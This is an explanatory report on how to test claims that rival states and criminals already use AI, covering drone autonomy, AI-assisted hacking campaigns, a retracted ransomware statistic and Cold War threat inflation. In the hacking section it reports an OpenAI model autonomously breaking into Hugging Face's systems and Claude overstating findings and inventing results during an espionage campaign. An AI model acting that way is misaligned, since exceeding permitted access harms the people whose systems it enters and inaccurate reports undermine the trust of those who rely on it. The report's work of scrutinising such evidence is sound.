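People still do most of the work in drone attacks. Wang and colleagues note that operators fly most of the drones by hand and that the drones don't coordinate with one another. According to CSIS, a single attack by a small piloted drone takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone who watches the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to strike.

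AI helps with narrower jobs. Navigation software can keep a drone on course when jamming blocks satellite signals, and recognition software can pick out likely vehicles in the drone's video. CSIS describes both as routine in Ukraine. Some drones also have terminal guidance, in which the pilot chooses a target and the software steers the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. A drone with these features is not an autonomous weapon system, because a person still selects the target.

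Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small computer that can run image recognition on board, and that the drone could search for and select targets by itself. The computer is good evidence that the V2U could look for targets without a radio link. Investigators would need its software and flight records, or observations of many attacks, to learn how often it selected a target by itself and how often it chose correctly.

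Ukraine seems to be ahead of Russia in software that coordinates drones. Its Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, and helps units keep track of whose drone is where. Russian military theorists have named Delta as a Ukrainian advantage, and Moscow is building an equivalent called Svod, although Russian drone units already use a civilian-built system, Glaz/Groza. An American general who wants something like Delta has a decent argument, but most of it is based on the success of a friendly country rather than an adversary.

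### Rival intelligence services

There is less public evidence about intelligence services than about militaries, because they don't display their equipment. State-backed hacking is a partial exception, because AI companies publish accounts of the misuse they detect. For intelligence analysis, most of the public evidence is near the bottom of the ranking. The security company Recorded Future (2025) found PLA patent applications for using generative AI to write reports from open sources and to process satellite images. A Chinese defence research institute proposed in December 2024 to train a model on five kinds of intelligence, including human sources and intercepted signals. A patent application shows that somebody thought the idea worth trying, but not that any analyst has the tool.

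The evidence on influence operations is similar. One request in the CSET dataset was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, and swap people's faces in videos. Another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. Probasco and colleagues write that China is "reportedly" already using generative AI in campaigns aimed at Taiwan. The Pentagon says that China invested in AI for information campaigns, among other military uses, during 2024, and describes language models as useful for tailoring false content to an audience. To establish the effect premise, an official would also have to show how many people saw the material and whether it changed what they believed or did.

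The claim that rivals already use AI is easy to accept for surveillance. Most large Chinese cities are full of cameras that can recognise people by their faces and the way they walk. The newest tools are less impressive, since Jamestown found that police projects with DeepSeek were mostly pilots and that officers mainly used the model to draft documents. The harm falls on people in China, above all in Tibet and Xinjiang. The cameras also make work harder for foreign spies in Chinese cities, so the CIA has reason to care about them, but they don't put a police force in Manchester at a disadvantage.

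### When the evidence is secret

Official assessments express two kinds of uncertainty, and readers often mix them up. *Likelihood* is how probable analysts think something is, and *confidence* is how well supported they think that judgment is. American agencies generally reserve high confidence for judgments that rest on good information from several sources. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated enough, and low confidence means it is thin, fragmentary or doubtful. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. The same analyst may think a rival has "probably" fielded a secret system but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one informant.

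The ODNI directive on analytic standards tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, to avoid this confusion. Readers also need to know what the likelihood refers to. The Pentagon report says advanced microchips "will almost certainly underwrite" the PLA's concept of faster decisions and uncrewed combat. On ODNI's scale, "almost certainly" means at least 95 per cent. But that likelihood applies to the future role of chips in something the PLA hopes to do, and the report doesn't claim that the concept works.

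An official who says that the proof is classified can usually still answer these questions without exposing a source:

- Is the secret evidence about possession, use or effect?
- What likelihood and what confidence level did the analysts give, and did any agency disagree?
- Does the evidence come from several independent sources, and has any of them seen the system work outside a demonstration?
- How old is the newest information?
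- What would the agencies expect to see if the rival did not have the capability, and have they looked for it?

The person who reads the assessment for a legislator should not work for the agency that wants the system, and should check that the official's public statement matches the assessment.

More evidence may be coming, because the White House memorandum orders the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI. The order covers "applications and uses" and "governance and policies" as well as technology, so the intelligence could be used to test both the premise that rivals are using AI and Trump's claim that they lack oversight.

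However, the order focuses on foreign AI that poses "a threat" to the United States. Suppose an analyst learns that a Chinese targeting program mistakes fishing boats for warships and that its crews have stopped using it. A legislator would want to know this, but the program isn't much of a threat, so the finding could easily get low priority. Collecting more intelligence also tends to uncover more programmes, so the number of known Chinese AI projects would probably rise even if China started nothing new, and an official could present the increase as a surge.

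So the order may well do more to support the premise than to test it. Congress could easily change that by asking the director for a yearly list of foreign military AI programmes that failed, stalled or stayed in storage, alongside the list of those in use. It could also ask for forecasts with dates and likelihoods, and later compare them with what happened.

### Checking one claim

CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the United States must start experimenting with autonomy now because Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine" and gains experience each time it uses them. This claim is a fair test of the "adversaries already have it" argument because it is specific and CSIS offers it as a reason to act.

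*Possession.* Earlier in the same paper, CSIS writes that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest, with the V2U. The two statements are consistent only if CSIS applies a looser standard for "fully autonomous" in one than in the other. The stricter standard requires a drone to accept a goal, plan its own route, find its target and decide how to strike it. The looser standard requires only that a drone select and attack a target without an operator, and Russia very likely has one that meets it.

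Russia is using the V2U drone in the war, which is much better evidence than a trial or an announcement. But "fielding" could mean dozens or thousands, and CSIS gives no number.

CSIS points out that Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in October 2025, against 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. This figure, like the 80 per cent of strike missions, covers drones in general, most of which don't choose their own targets. CSIS doesn't compare the V2U's hit rate with that of a piloted drone. The claim about learning also needs support, since an attack drone destroys itself and one without a radio link sends no data back. Russian crews may learn by watching from a second drone, though hardly from every attack.

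CSIS's main proposal is government-owned software that can coordinate any manufacturer's drones. The case for it is based on Delta and on the US services' habit of each building their own version, so it would be about as strong if the V2U didn't exist. The V2U is more relevant to the proposal to experiment with autonomy and to the case for defences that don't rely on jamming a radio link.

CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and calls for experiments on training grounds to begin sooner, with systematic evaluation of where the software fails. The rest of the paper would not support an official who quoted the sentence about Russia to justify waiving tests before fielding.

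CSIS wants to keep the principles that distinguish American forces from their adversaries, but it doesn't estimate how Russia or China would respond to American autonomous weapons. This omission is tolerable for experiments at home, but it would matter a great deal if the United States fielded the weapons.

The evidence supports the claim that Russia is using at least one type of drone in Ukraine that can probably select its own targets, in unknown numbers and with unknown success. That is enough to justify the experiments. Before anyone fields an American equivalent, it would be most useful to know how often the V2U hits a real military target when jamming has cut its radio link, compared with a piloted drone in the same conditions. The Pentagon can ask the Ukrainian units that the V2U attacks, which are the most likely to know.

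## Checking what criminals and hackers do with AI

Criminals and hackers are easier to check on than armies, partly because many of them use commercial AI services whose owners can see their requests. A listener mostly needs to find out what kind of evidence an official has.

### What each source can see

A *provider report* is an AI company's published account of misuse it found on its own service. It is usually the best evidence for the use premise, because the company can read what the user asked for and what the model did, while a victim sees only the result. But a provider can't see what the same person does elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos, apparently for use with other models. And if criminals run a downloaded model on their own computers, no provider can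 see what they do with it.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel the company has found. The cases show what some attackers manage to do, but not how many attackers do it. Google has a wider view than most providers. The May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also draws on the work of Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for clients.

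Police threat assessments combine case files with the opinions of people who work in the field. Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) draws on contributions from member states, partner countries, other EU bodies, private companies and academic advisers. That breadth lets Europol notice patterns that a single force would miss, but a reader often can't tell whether a sentence is based on hundreds of cases or on one adviser's impression. For instance, Europol warns that autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks run entirely by AI, but gives no date or likelihood for this forecast.

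Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) is newer and narrower. Its subtitle names encryption, proxies and AI as the things expanding cybercrime. Criminals were using encryption and proxies, which are servers that hide where internet traffic comes from, long before chatbots existed. According to Riehle (2026), in *IOCTA 2026*, Europol published the assessment on 28 April and it covers 2025, so it doesn't include this year's hacking cases. The assessment's four chapters cover what enables cybercrime, the infrastructure behind online fraud, cyber-attacks, and the sexual exploitation of children online. An official who cites it as evidence that criminals use AI should be able to say which of these crimes the evidence is about.

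Victims' reports, such as the FBI complaints that mentioned AI, provide real counts, but victims are poor judges of whether AI was involved. Someone who lost money to a fluent email can't know whether a model wrote it, and someone fooled by a good impressionist may blame a cloned voice. So the FBI's count could be too high or too low, and nobody can correct it without investigating a sample of the cases.

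Counts of AI-made images of child sexual abuse have a similar problem, since analysts have to judge whether an image is synthetic and will miss more as the software improves. The unit also matters. One "report" may contain a single file or thousands, and the number of reports can jump because a company starts scanning more of what it stores. Even so, an adversary claim about this crime needs less support than most. Making and sharing such an image is itself the harm, so a sound count largely establishes both the use premise and the effect premise.

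Security companies' figures are the hardest to check. These companies see attacks on their own customers, often keep the data private, and sell protection against the danger they measure.

### From faster work to automated break-ins

In January 2025 Google reported that hackers were using its Gemini model to work faster but had not gained new abilities from it. OpenAI similarly reported that October that criminals were mostly adding AI to their existing ways of working. For example, a scam network apparently based in Cambodia wanted to use AI to be more efficient and make fewer mistakes.

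A month later, on 5 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that adversaries were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains". Some had deployed malicious software that used AI to change its behaviour while running, and Google called this a "new operational phase".

The same month, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the attackers had to check its work.

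Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so nobody outside the company could look for the same intruders or confirm the story. Some also doubted that the AI had done much that older automated tools couldn't do. The first objection was fair, and Anthropic has since partly answered it by listing such traces for several cases in its 2026 report. The second is harder to settle. The "80 to 90 per cent" figure refers to the AI's share of the work, and a person who does very little of the work may still make all the decisions that matter, such as picking the target and approving the theft.

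Google's later reports give different impressions depending on which edition an official quotes. In February 2026, Google's review of the last three months of 2025 again described "productivity gains", along with early signs and proofs of concept. Google had announced a new phase during those same months. Both descriptions can be true if a few groups were trying novel software while most were using chatbots to write and search.

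By May, Google was describing a move towards "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers. In its announcement of the findings, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the company said it had for the first time caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that. The finding is important, but the announcement describes only one such exploit, and "industrial-scale" is Google's description of a trend for which it has seen more evidence than it has published.

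The warnings have continued to grow stronger. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, summarised Google's September report as finding that criminals and state-backed hackers increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks. On 16 November, Google announced that attackers' use of AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published the same day, presented the company's own AI defence product as an answer.

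OpenAI's recent reports are less alarming, partly because they are mostly about other kinds of misuse. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, are largely of scams and covert influence campaigns, and OpenAI observed that the people behind them typically combined AI with traditional tools. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a campaign to promote a supposed expert institute in Israel. Its website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. The campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI put the AI activity, the non-AI activity and the impact under separate headings, and other companies should do the same, because it makes the effect premise much easier to judge.

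### What the 2026 cases establish

Anthropic's September report has the most detailed evidence of what hackers achieve with AI. In one case, a Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa. AI automated much of the operation, and the people running it intervened mainly to refine the automation.

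Criminals did comparable damage. Anthropic suspects several hackers it banned were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another theft, they collected login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. A single French-speaking activist obtained about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

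These counts of what was stolen leave little doubt about the possession and use premises. An official who says that hostile states and criminals already use AI to break into networks is right, and the harm is real. How much of that harm is due to AI remains uncertain. Anthropic asserts that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. It tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm an attacker did with AI than they would have done without it, but nobody can observe the same campaign without AI. The best substitute would be to compare these campaigns with what ShinyHunters and Midnight Blizzard did in earlier years, since both groups were breaking into large organisations before they had these tools.

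Being targeted also doesn't make an organisation a victim. In another of Anthropic's cases, Chinese-speaking hackers, probably living in Changsha, targeted roughly 50 organisations around the world. Anthropic describes successful thefts or access at an education company, a retailer and a Southeast Asian government agency. It adds that the group concentrated its hands-on efforts on victims inside China. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased version of Claude, but never did.

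Two of the hackers in the Changsha case were undergraduates. Anthropic sensibly concludes that investigators can no longer infer much about who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it is. Some attackers also run their AI on stolen accounts, so their activity appears to come from the accounts' owners. These are reasons to doubt a claim that an attack was so advanced that it must have come from a hostile state.

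An attack that uses AI may not have come from an adversary. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know who was responsible and had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. One of them had not yet been released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Anyone who cited the break-in during those five days as proof of what adversaries can do would have been describing an accident at an American company.

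### How 80 per cent of ransomware became "AI-driven"

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. On 10 April 2025, two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two employees of the security company Safe Security finished a working paper about it, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that they had analysed 2,811 ransomware attacks and that "AI-enabled" groups were behind 2,272 of them, or 80.83 per cent. In the summary this became "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". They also made the usual argument about adversaries, that regulation and ethics hold defenders back while attackers use AI "with fewer restrictions".

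On 11 September, Sivesind (2025) repeated the figure on a security news site in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, writing that AI had powered "a staggering 80.83%" of the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

That autumn, security researchers who track ransomware gangs read the paper. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous" and said that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major gang as using AI, and that the description was untrue of the many gangs he monitors. Marcus Hutchins said he laughed at the title and then harder at the methodology, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. The post, Church's *AI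 cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, now has an editor's note saying that MIT has removed its references to the paper.

Michael Siegel, the lead researcher, replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. The first point may well be true. But if a way to measure AI use still has to be found, it is odd that the paper gave a percentage to two decimal places.

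Nobody needed to be an expert on ransomware to catch the problem. Four checks would have been enough:

1. Find the denominator: a percentage of what?
2. Find the definition of "AI-enabled".
3. Ask what the same crime looked like before AI.
4. Look for a second source that did its own counting.

The paper's own tables answer the first two. This one combines them, with the source that the researchers cited beside each gang's name.

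| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | In the "AI-enabled" total? | Source cited beside the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government page on the gang |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government page on the gang |
| Play | 340 | No | None |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | None |
| Black Basta | 189 | Yes | US government page on the gang |
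| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | US government page on the gang |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security company's article on stopping an attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Page about one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Security company's article on its alleged use of AI |

The attacks in the table add up to 2,811, which Siegel and colleagues called the total number of recorded ransomware attacks. But that total covers only ten gangs. The researchers had picked these ten as the top "AI-associated" gangs and then counted eight of them as AI-enabled, so 80.83 per cent is the eight gangs' share of the ten gangs' attacks. Elsewhere they wrote that the ten account for almost 80 per cent of all ransomware attacks. If that is right, the eight account for about 65 per cent of all attacks, and counting all of those as AI-enabled assumes that every one used AI.

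But the paper gives no reason to believe that every one did. Siegel and colleagues counted an attack as AI-enabled if they believed that the gang behind it used AI. They did not say how much use was enough, or for what, and they did not show that AI played a part in any particular attack. Their total includes Akira's 314 attacks from 2024, for which they cited a source that predicts what Akira might do in 2025. For their broader list of hackers who use AI, they also cited a Microsoft article and a list on the software-sharing site GitHub. Some members of these gangs surely used a chatbot for something in 2024, but so did many other people, and it doesn't show that the gangs used AI in their attacks. If only FunkSec's attacks counted, the share would be under 3 per cent.

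The paper also treats ordinary automation as AI, a mistake that a comparison with earlier ransomware would have exposed. Siegel and colleagues gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of "AI-powered" attacks, but both date from 2017 and spread from computer to computer by following fixed instructions. They also credited AI with LockBit's habit of striking at night, at weekends and on holidays, although burglars have long chosen such times without it.

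Busy people are most likely to get the last check wrong, because a figure that appears in several places seems to have several sources. Sivesind's article looked like support for the 80 per cent figure but was a retelling of the paper, so an official who cited both would have had only one source. It would have taken no more than an afternoon to ask a separate source, such as a company that investigates ransomware attacks, a police force that had seized a gang's computers, or somebody like Beaumont who tracks the gangs.

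The same checks give a different result for Anthropic's account of the Russian hackers. The account has no denominator, since Anthropic doesn't say what share of state-backed hacking involves AI. An official can therefore use it to show that some hackers work this way, but not that most do. The definition is clear, because Anthropic could see Claude doing the work, but there is no comparison with earlier years. Microsoft provides a second source. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, it reported on the technique that the hackers used against hotel guests, so the operation very likely took place. Anthropic is still the main source on the AI's part in it. A legislator who needs to know how much faster the hackers had become could ask the Ukrainian agencies that have defended against Russian hackers for years.

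## Correcting for exaggeration

Legislators often have to act on an adversary claim before anyone can check it properly. It would help them to know whether such claims usually overstate what the adversary has, and by how much. Military AI is too new to have much of a record. But governments have opened many of their files from the Second World War and the Cold War, so historians can compare what officials feared with what the other side had.

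### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviets would soon have ready to fire. The table gives their estimates for around mid-1961.

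| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBMs around mid-1961 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | The agencies jointly | Up to 500 |
| November 1959 | Head of Air Force intelligence | 185 on launchers |
| February 1960 | The agencies jointly | 140 to 200 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| September 1961 | The agencies jointly | 10 to 25 |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 50 |

The joint figures are from a 1968 review by Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The Army and Navy figure is from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the 1959 Air Force forecast is from the history site Weapons and Warfare.

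Even the last joint figure was too high. By October 1963 the agencies had concluded that the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM on only four launchers, all at one site, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). By that count, the forecast of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and had little reason to exaggerate the need for missiles, but their figure was still about twelve times too high. A legislator who picked the lowest estimate would therefore still have been badly wrong.

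The possession premise was true, because the Soviets did have the missile. The error was about how widely they had deployed it. In a briefing note of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, wrote that the agencies stood on "reasonably firm ground" about the missile's tests and performance, because they had detected virtually every successful launch. He called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and wrote that he would have preferred to give no numbers. The agencies gave them anyway because the missile was such a grave threat. The case suggests that officials demand figures most insistently when the danger is greatest, even if the evidence is poor.

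Stoertz recorded that the CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, and that every agency could register a dissent. But the agencies and advisers were all interpreting the same thin evidence. The agencies also reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment didn't show a lack of deployment. This was reasonable when they could observe so little of Soviet territory, but it meant that finding no deployed missiles could not lower the estimate.

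The agencies corrected the error when they got better evidence. Spy satellites and other sources gave them good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs, and many of the suspected sites were empty. The Soviets had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and to work on a better one. The agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The CIA had previously forecast 400 for that date and the Air Force 700. In October 1963 the agencies counted 105 to 120, so their new forecast was about right.

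The same estimate of September 1961 confirmed that the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within reach of Europe. Anyone who had learned to divide every claim about Soviet missiles by ten would have underestimated the number aimed at European cities such as London and Paris.

By then the fear had affected American policy. The agencies had kept their estimates secret, but politicians on both sides used their gist in public, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history, that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to immediately start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. The United States was in fact ahead in missiles. After the estimates were corrected, it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, having found other reasons to do so.

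### The German bomb and the psychic spies

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only eight months before, and it became the main reason for the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944, had persuaded himself that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one.

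In November 1944 an American team searching captured offices in Strasbourg found papers showing that German scientists were far from building a bomb. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had given up, he decided he no longer had a reason to be at Los Alamos. He left the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project tested its first bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

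In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled why his colleagues had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The argument about Japan may have been a good one, and historians still dispute it, but the government had begun the project for another reason. By the time that argument mattered, the project employed over 100,000 people. Officials who adopt an AI system because a rival has one should write down at the start what they will do if they learn that the rival doesn't.

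American research on psychic spying began with a weaker premise. In 1972 the CIA started funding experiments at the Stanford Research Institute in California on "remote viewing", in which a person tries to describe a distant place using only the mind. Reports of Soviet research on telepathy and similar powers were a large part of the justification. The Army and the Defense Intelligence Agency later took over the work, which ran under several names, the last being Star Gate. It cost about $20 million over more than two decades.

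In 1995 the CIA commissioned an evaluation of remote viewing from the American Institutes for Research. Of its two expert reviewers, the statistician Jessica Utts thought the laboratory results showed a real effect, and the psychologist Ray Hyman thought they did not. The evaluators concluded that remote viewing had never produced information that guided an intelligence operation. The government closed the programme that year.

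The Soviets had been doing such research, so the possession premise was true in a narrow sense, but nobody had shown that the research gave them any ability to spy. A story about the Americans had partly prompted the Soviet work. Around 1960, French magazines reported that the US Navy had tested telepathy aboard the submarine *Nautilus*. The Navy denied it, but Leonid Vasiliev, a physiologist in Leningrad, cited the story when he argued that Soviet research on telepathy should resume.

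Spending a little money to find out whether a rival has found something useful can be sensible, even when the idea sounds absurd. Continuing the research for 23 years was less sensible. A National Research Council committee working for the Army had reported in 1988 that it found no scientific justification for believing in psychic powers.

### The bomb that came early

Officials have also underestimated their opponents. In July 1948 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union might conceivably have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 but most probably not until mid-1953 (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, Atomic Archive). According to a CIA history, analysts last repeated this projection on 24 August 1949. The Soviets exploded their first bomb five days later, nearly four years before the "most probable" date and about ten months before the earliest one.

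Soviet secrecy was partly to blame, as it was for the missile gap. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, adds that the CIA's analysts were so preoccupied with Soviet intentions in general that they neglected the nuclear question. So secrecy makes errors larger but doesn't determine their direction, and past embarrassment may have more influence on that. According to David (2020), a curator at the Smithsonian, American intelligence missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, including the first ICBM tests and Sputnik. Analysts who had underestimated the Soviets in 1949 and 1957 had an obvious reason to overestimate them in 1960.

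In October 1963 the agencies erred on the low side again, forecasting 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1969, when the Soviets in fact had roughly a thousand. Within a decade, the agencies' forecasts for this kind of weapon had been far too high, about right and much too low.

These cases can't provide a base rate, the share of all such claims that prove exaggerated. People remember the missile gap because the forecast was wrong, whereas a correct warning, like the one about the medium-range missiles, soon becomes an ordinary fact without a name. To estimate the base rate, researchers would have to list every dated claim from some period, regardless of outcome, and score them all.

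A contributor to The New York Review of Books, answering the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, argued that government experts had usually overestimated the Soviet threat, and that it had seldom exceeded their worst case. But staying below the worst case is weak evidence of overestimation, because a threat can do so and still exceed the agencies' best guess. Pavel Podvig found another overestimate, of Soviet ICBMs in the 1970s, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). Two large overestimates of the same weapon are worth knowing about, but they are not enough to support a percentage.

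A legislator can get further by asking how likely an official would be to make the claim if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives

odds after the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if true / chance of the claim if false).

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival has a working targeting system. An agency that wants money for a similar system then announces that the rival has one. If the agency had a 90 per cent chance of announcing this if it were true and a 60 per cent chance if it were false, the legislator's estimate should rise only to about 39 per cent. If the second figure were 10 per cent and the first unchanged, the estimate should rise to about 79 per cent.

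Discounting a claim therefore means letting it shift your beliefs less, not concluding that the rival has nothing. The chances in the formula are guesses, but an agency's record can inform them. An agency that has regularly told Congress when rival programmes failed is more credible when it reports one that works.

### Why the errors last

*Threat inflation* means describing a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann asked why open debate had not exposed the weak case for invading Iraq in 2003. The George W. Bush administration had said that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

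Kaufmann accepted that honest people can disagree about ambiguous evidence, so he looked for signs that officials had gone further:

- They make claims beyond what disinterested experts find plausible.
- They assume the worst on many questions that have little to do with one another.
- They apply a double standard to evidence, accepting weak reports of danger and rejecting better reports of safety.
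- They reason in a circle, for example by inferring hidden weapons from hostile intentions and hostile intentions from the weapons.

A legislator can look for these signs without access to classified information. An official who treats a Chinese tender as proof of a capability but an American tender as only a plan is applying a double standard.

Kaufmann's explanation relied heavily on the president's advantages. The White House controls the intelligence agencies and decides what to release, and the public tends to defer to it on foreign policy. The press, independent experts and the opposition party were too weak to correct the White House, particularly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

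Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz argued in *Fixing the Meaning of 9/11* (2007) that once nearly everyone had accepted the language of a "war on terror", leading Democrats had no politically safe way to oppose the invasion of Iraq, even if they doubted the case for it. They saw this as a bigger problem than a shortage of information. If they are right, declassifying more evidence won't correct an exaggeration unless somebody can use that evidence without too much political risk.

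Their argument seems relevant to AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes politicians of both American parties as agreeing that the country must not lose an AI race, and that regulation must therefore not slow the country down. The paper quotes a Republican member of the House who said that "we are in an arms race with China". A legislator who questions a particular claim about China can then seem to want to lose. The paper also points out that policy debates in Beijing are so closed that scholars have to infer China's intentions from public messages and successive versions of its rules.

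People can exaggerate a threat out of caution, without being dishonest. According to a CIA study of the agency's Cold War analysis, analysts tended to assume the worst plausible case because they believed that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only lead the country to prepare more than it needed to. But the people who read the estimates make the same allowance for caution, which exaggerates the threat further.

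For example, suppose analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival's system works, but report 40 per cent to be safe. A minister thinks that wrongly refusing to adopt a system in response is twice as bad as wrongly adopting one, and so will adopt one if the reported chance is above 33 per cent. The minister adopts the system, but would have refused it if the analysts had reported 20 per cent. Analysts should report what they believe and leave the caution to the person who decides. The minister can ask them whether they have already raised their estimate to be safe.

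Budgets also influence estimates. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, gave the highest figures for Soviet ones. Weapons and Warfare accuses the armed services of exploiting the fear to enlarge their budgets. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the Army and Navy were so wrong, or why the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, gave figures nearly as high as the Air Force's. Budget interests probably explain the differences between the agencies better than they explain the error they shared.

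Companies can profit from warning about an adversary's AI and from the measures proposed in response. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America's lead over China in AI was narrowing, and asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train its models on copyrighted work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that many prominent promoters of the race with China stand to gain directly from it, through investment and looser rules. The security industry has a similar interest, and two of the four people who wrote the withdrawn paper on "AI-driven" ransomware worked for a company that sells protection against cyberattacks.

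A company that gains from warning about a threat may still be right about it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that some people who describe China as racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat deliberately. Outsiders usually can't tell who is sincere, so it is more useful to look for the same finding from someone who gains nothing by it, or who would prefer it to be false. If a supplier provides the only evidence, an agency can at least hire someone else to assess the threat before asking that supplier for a price.

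### How the claim changes people's minds

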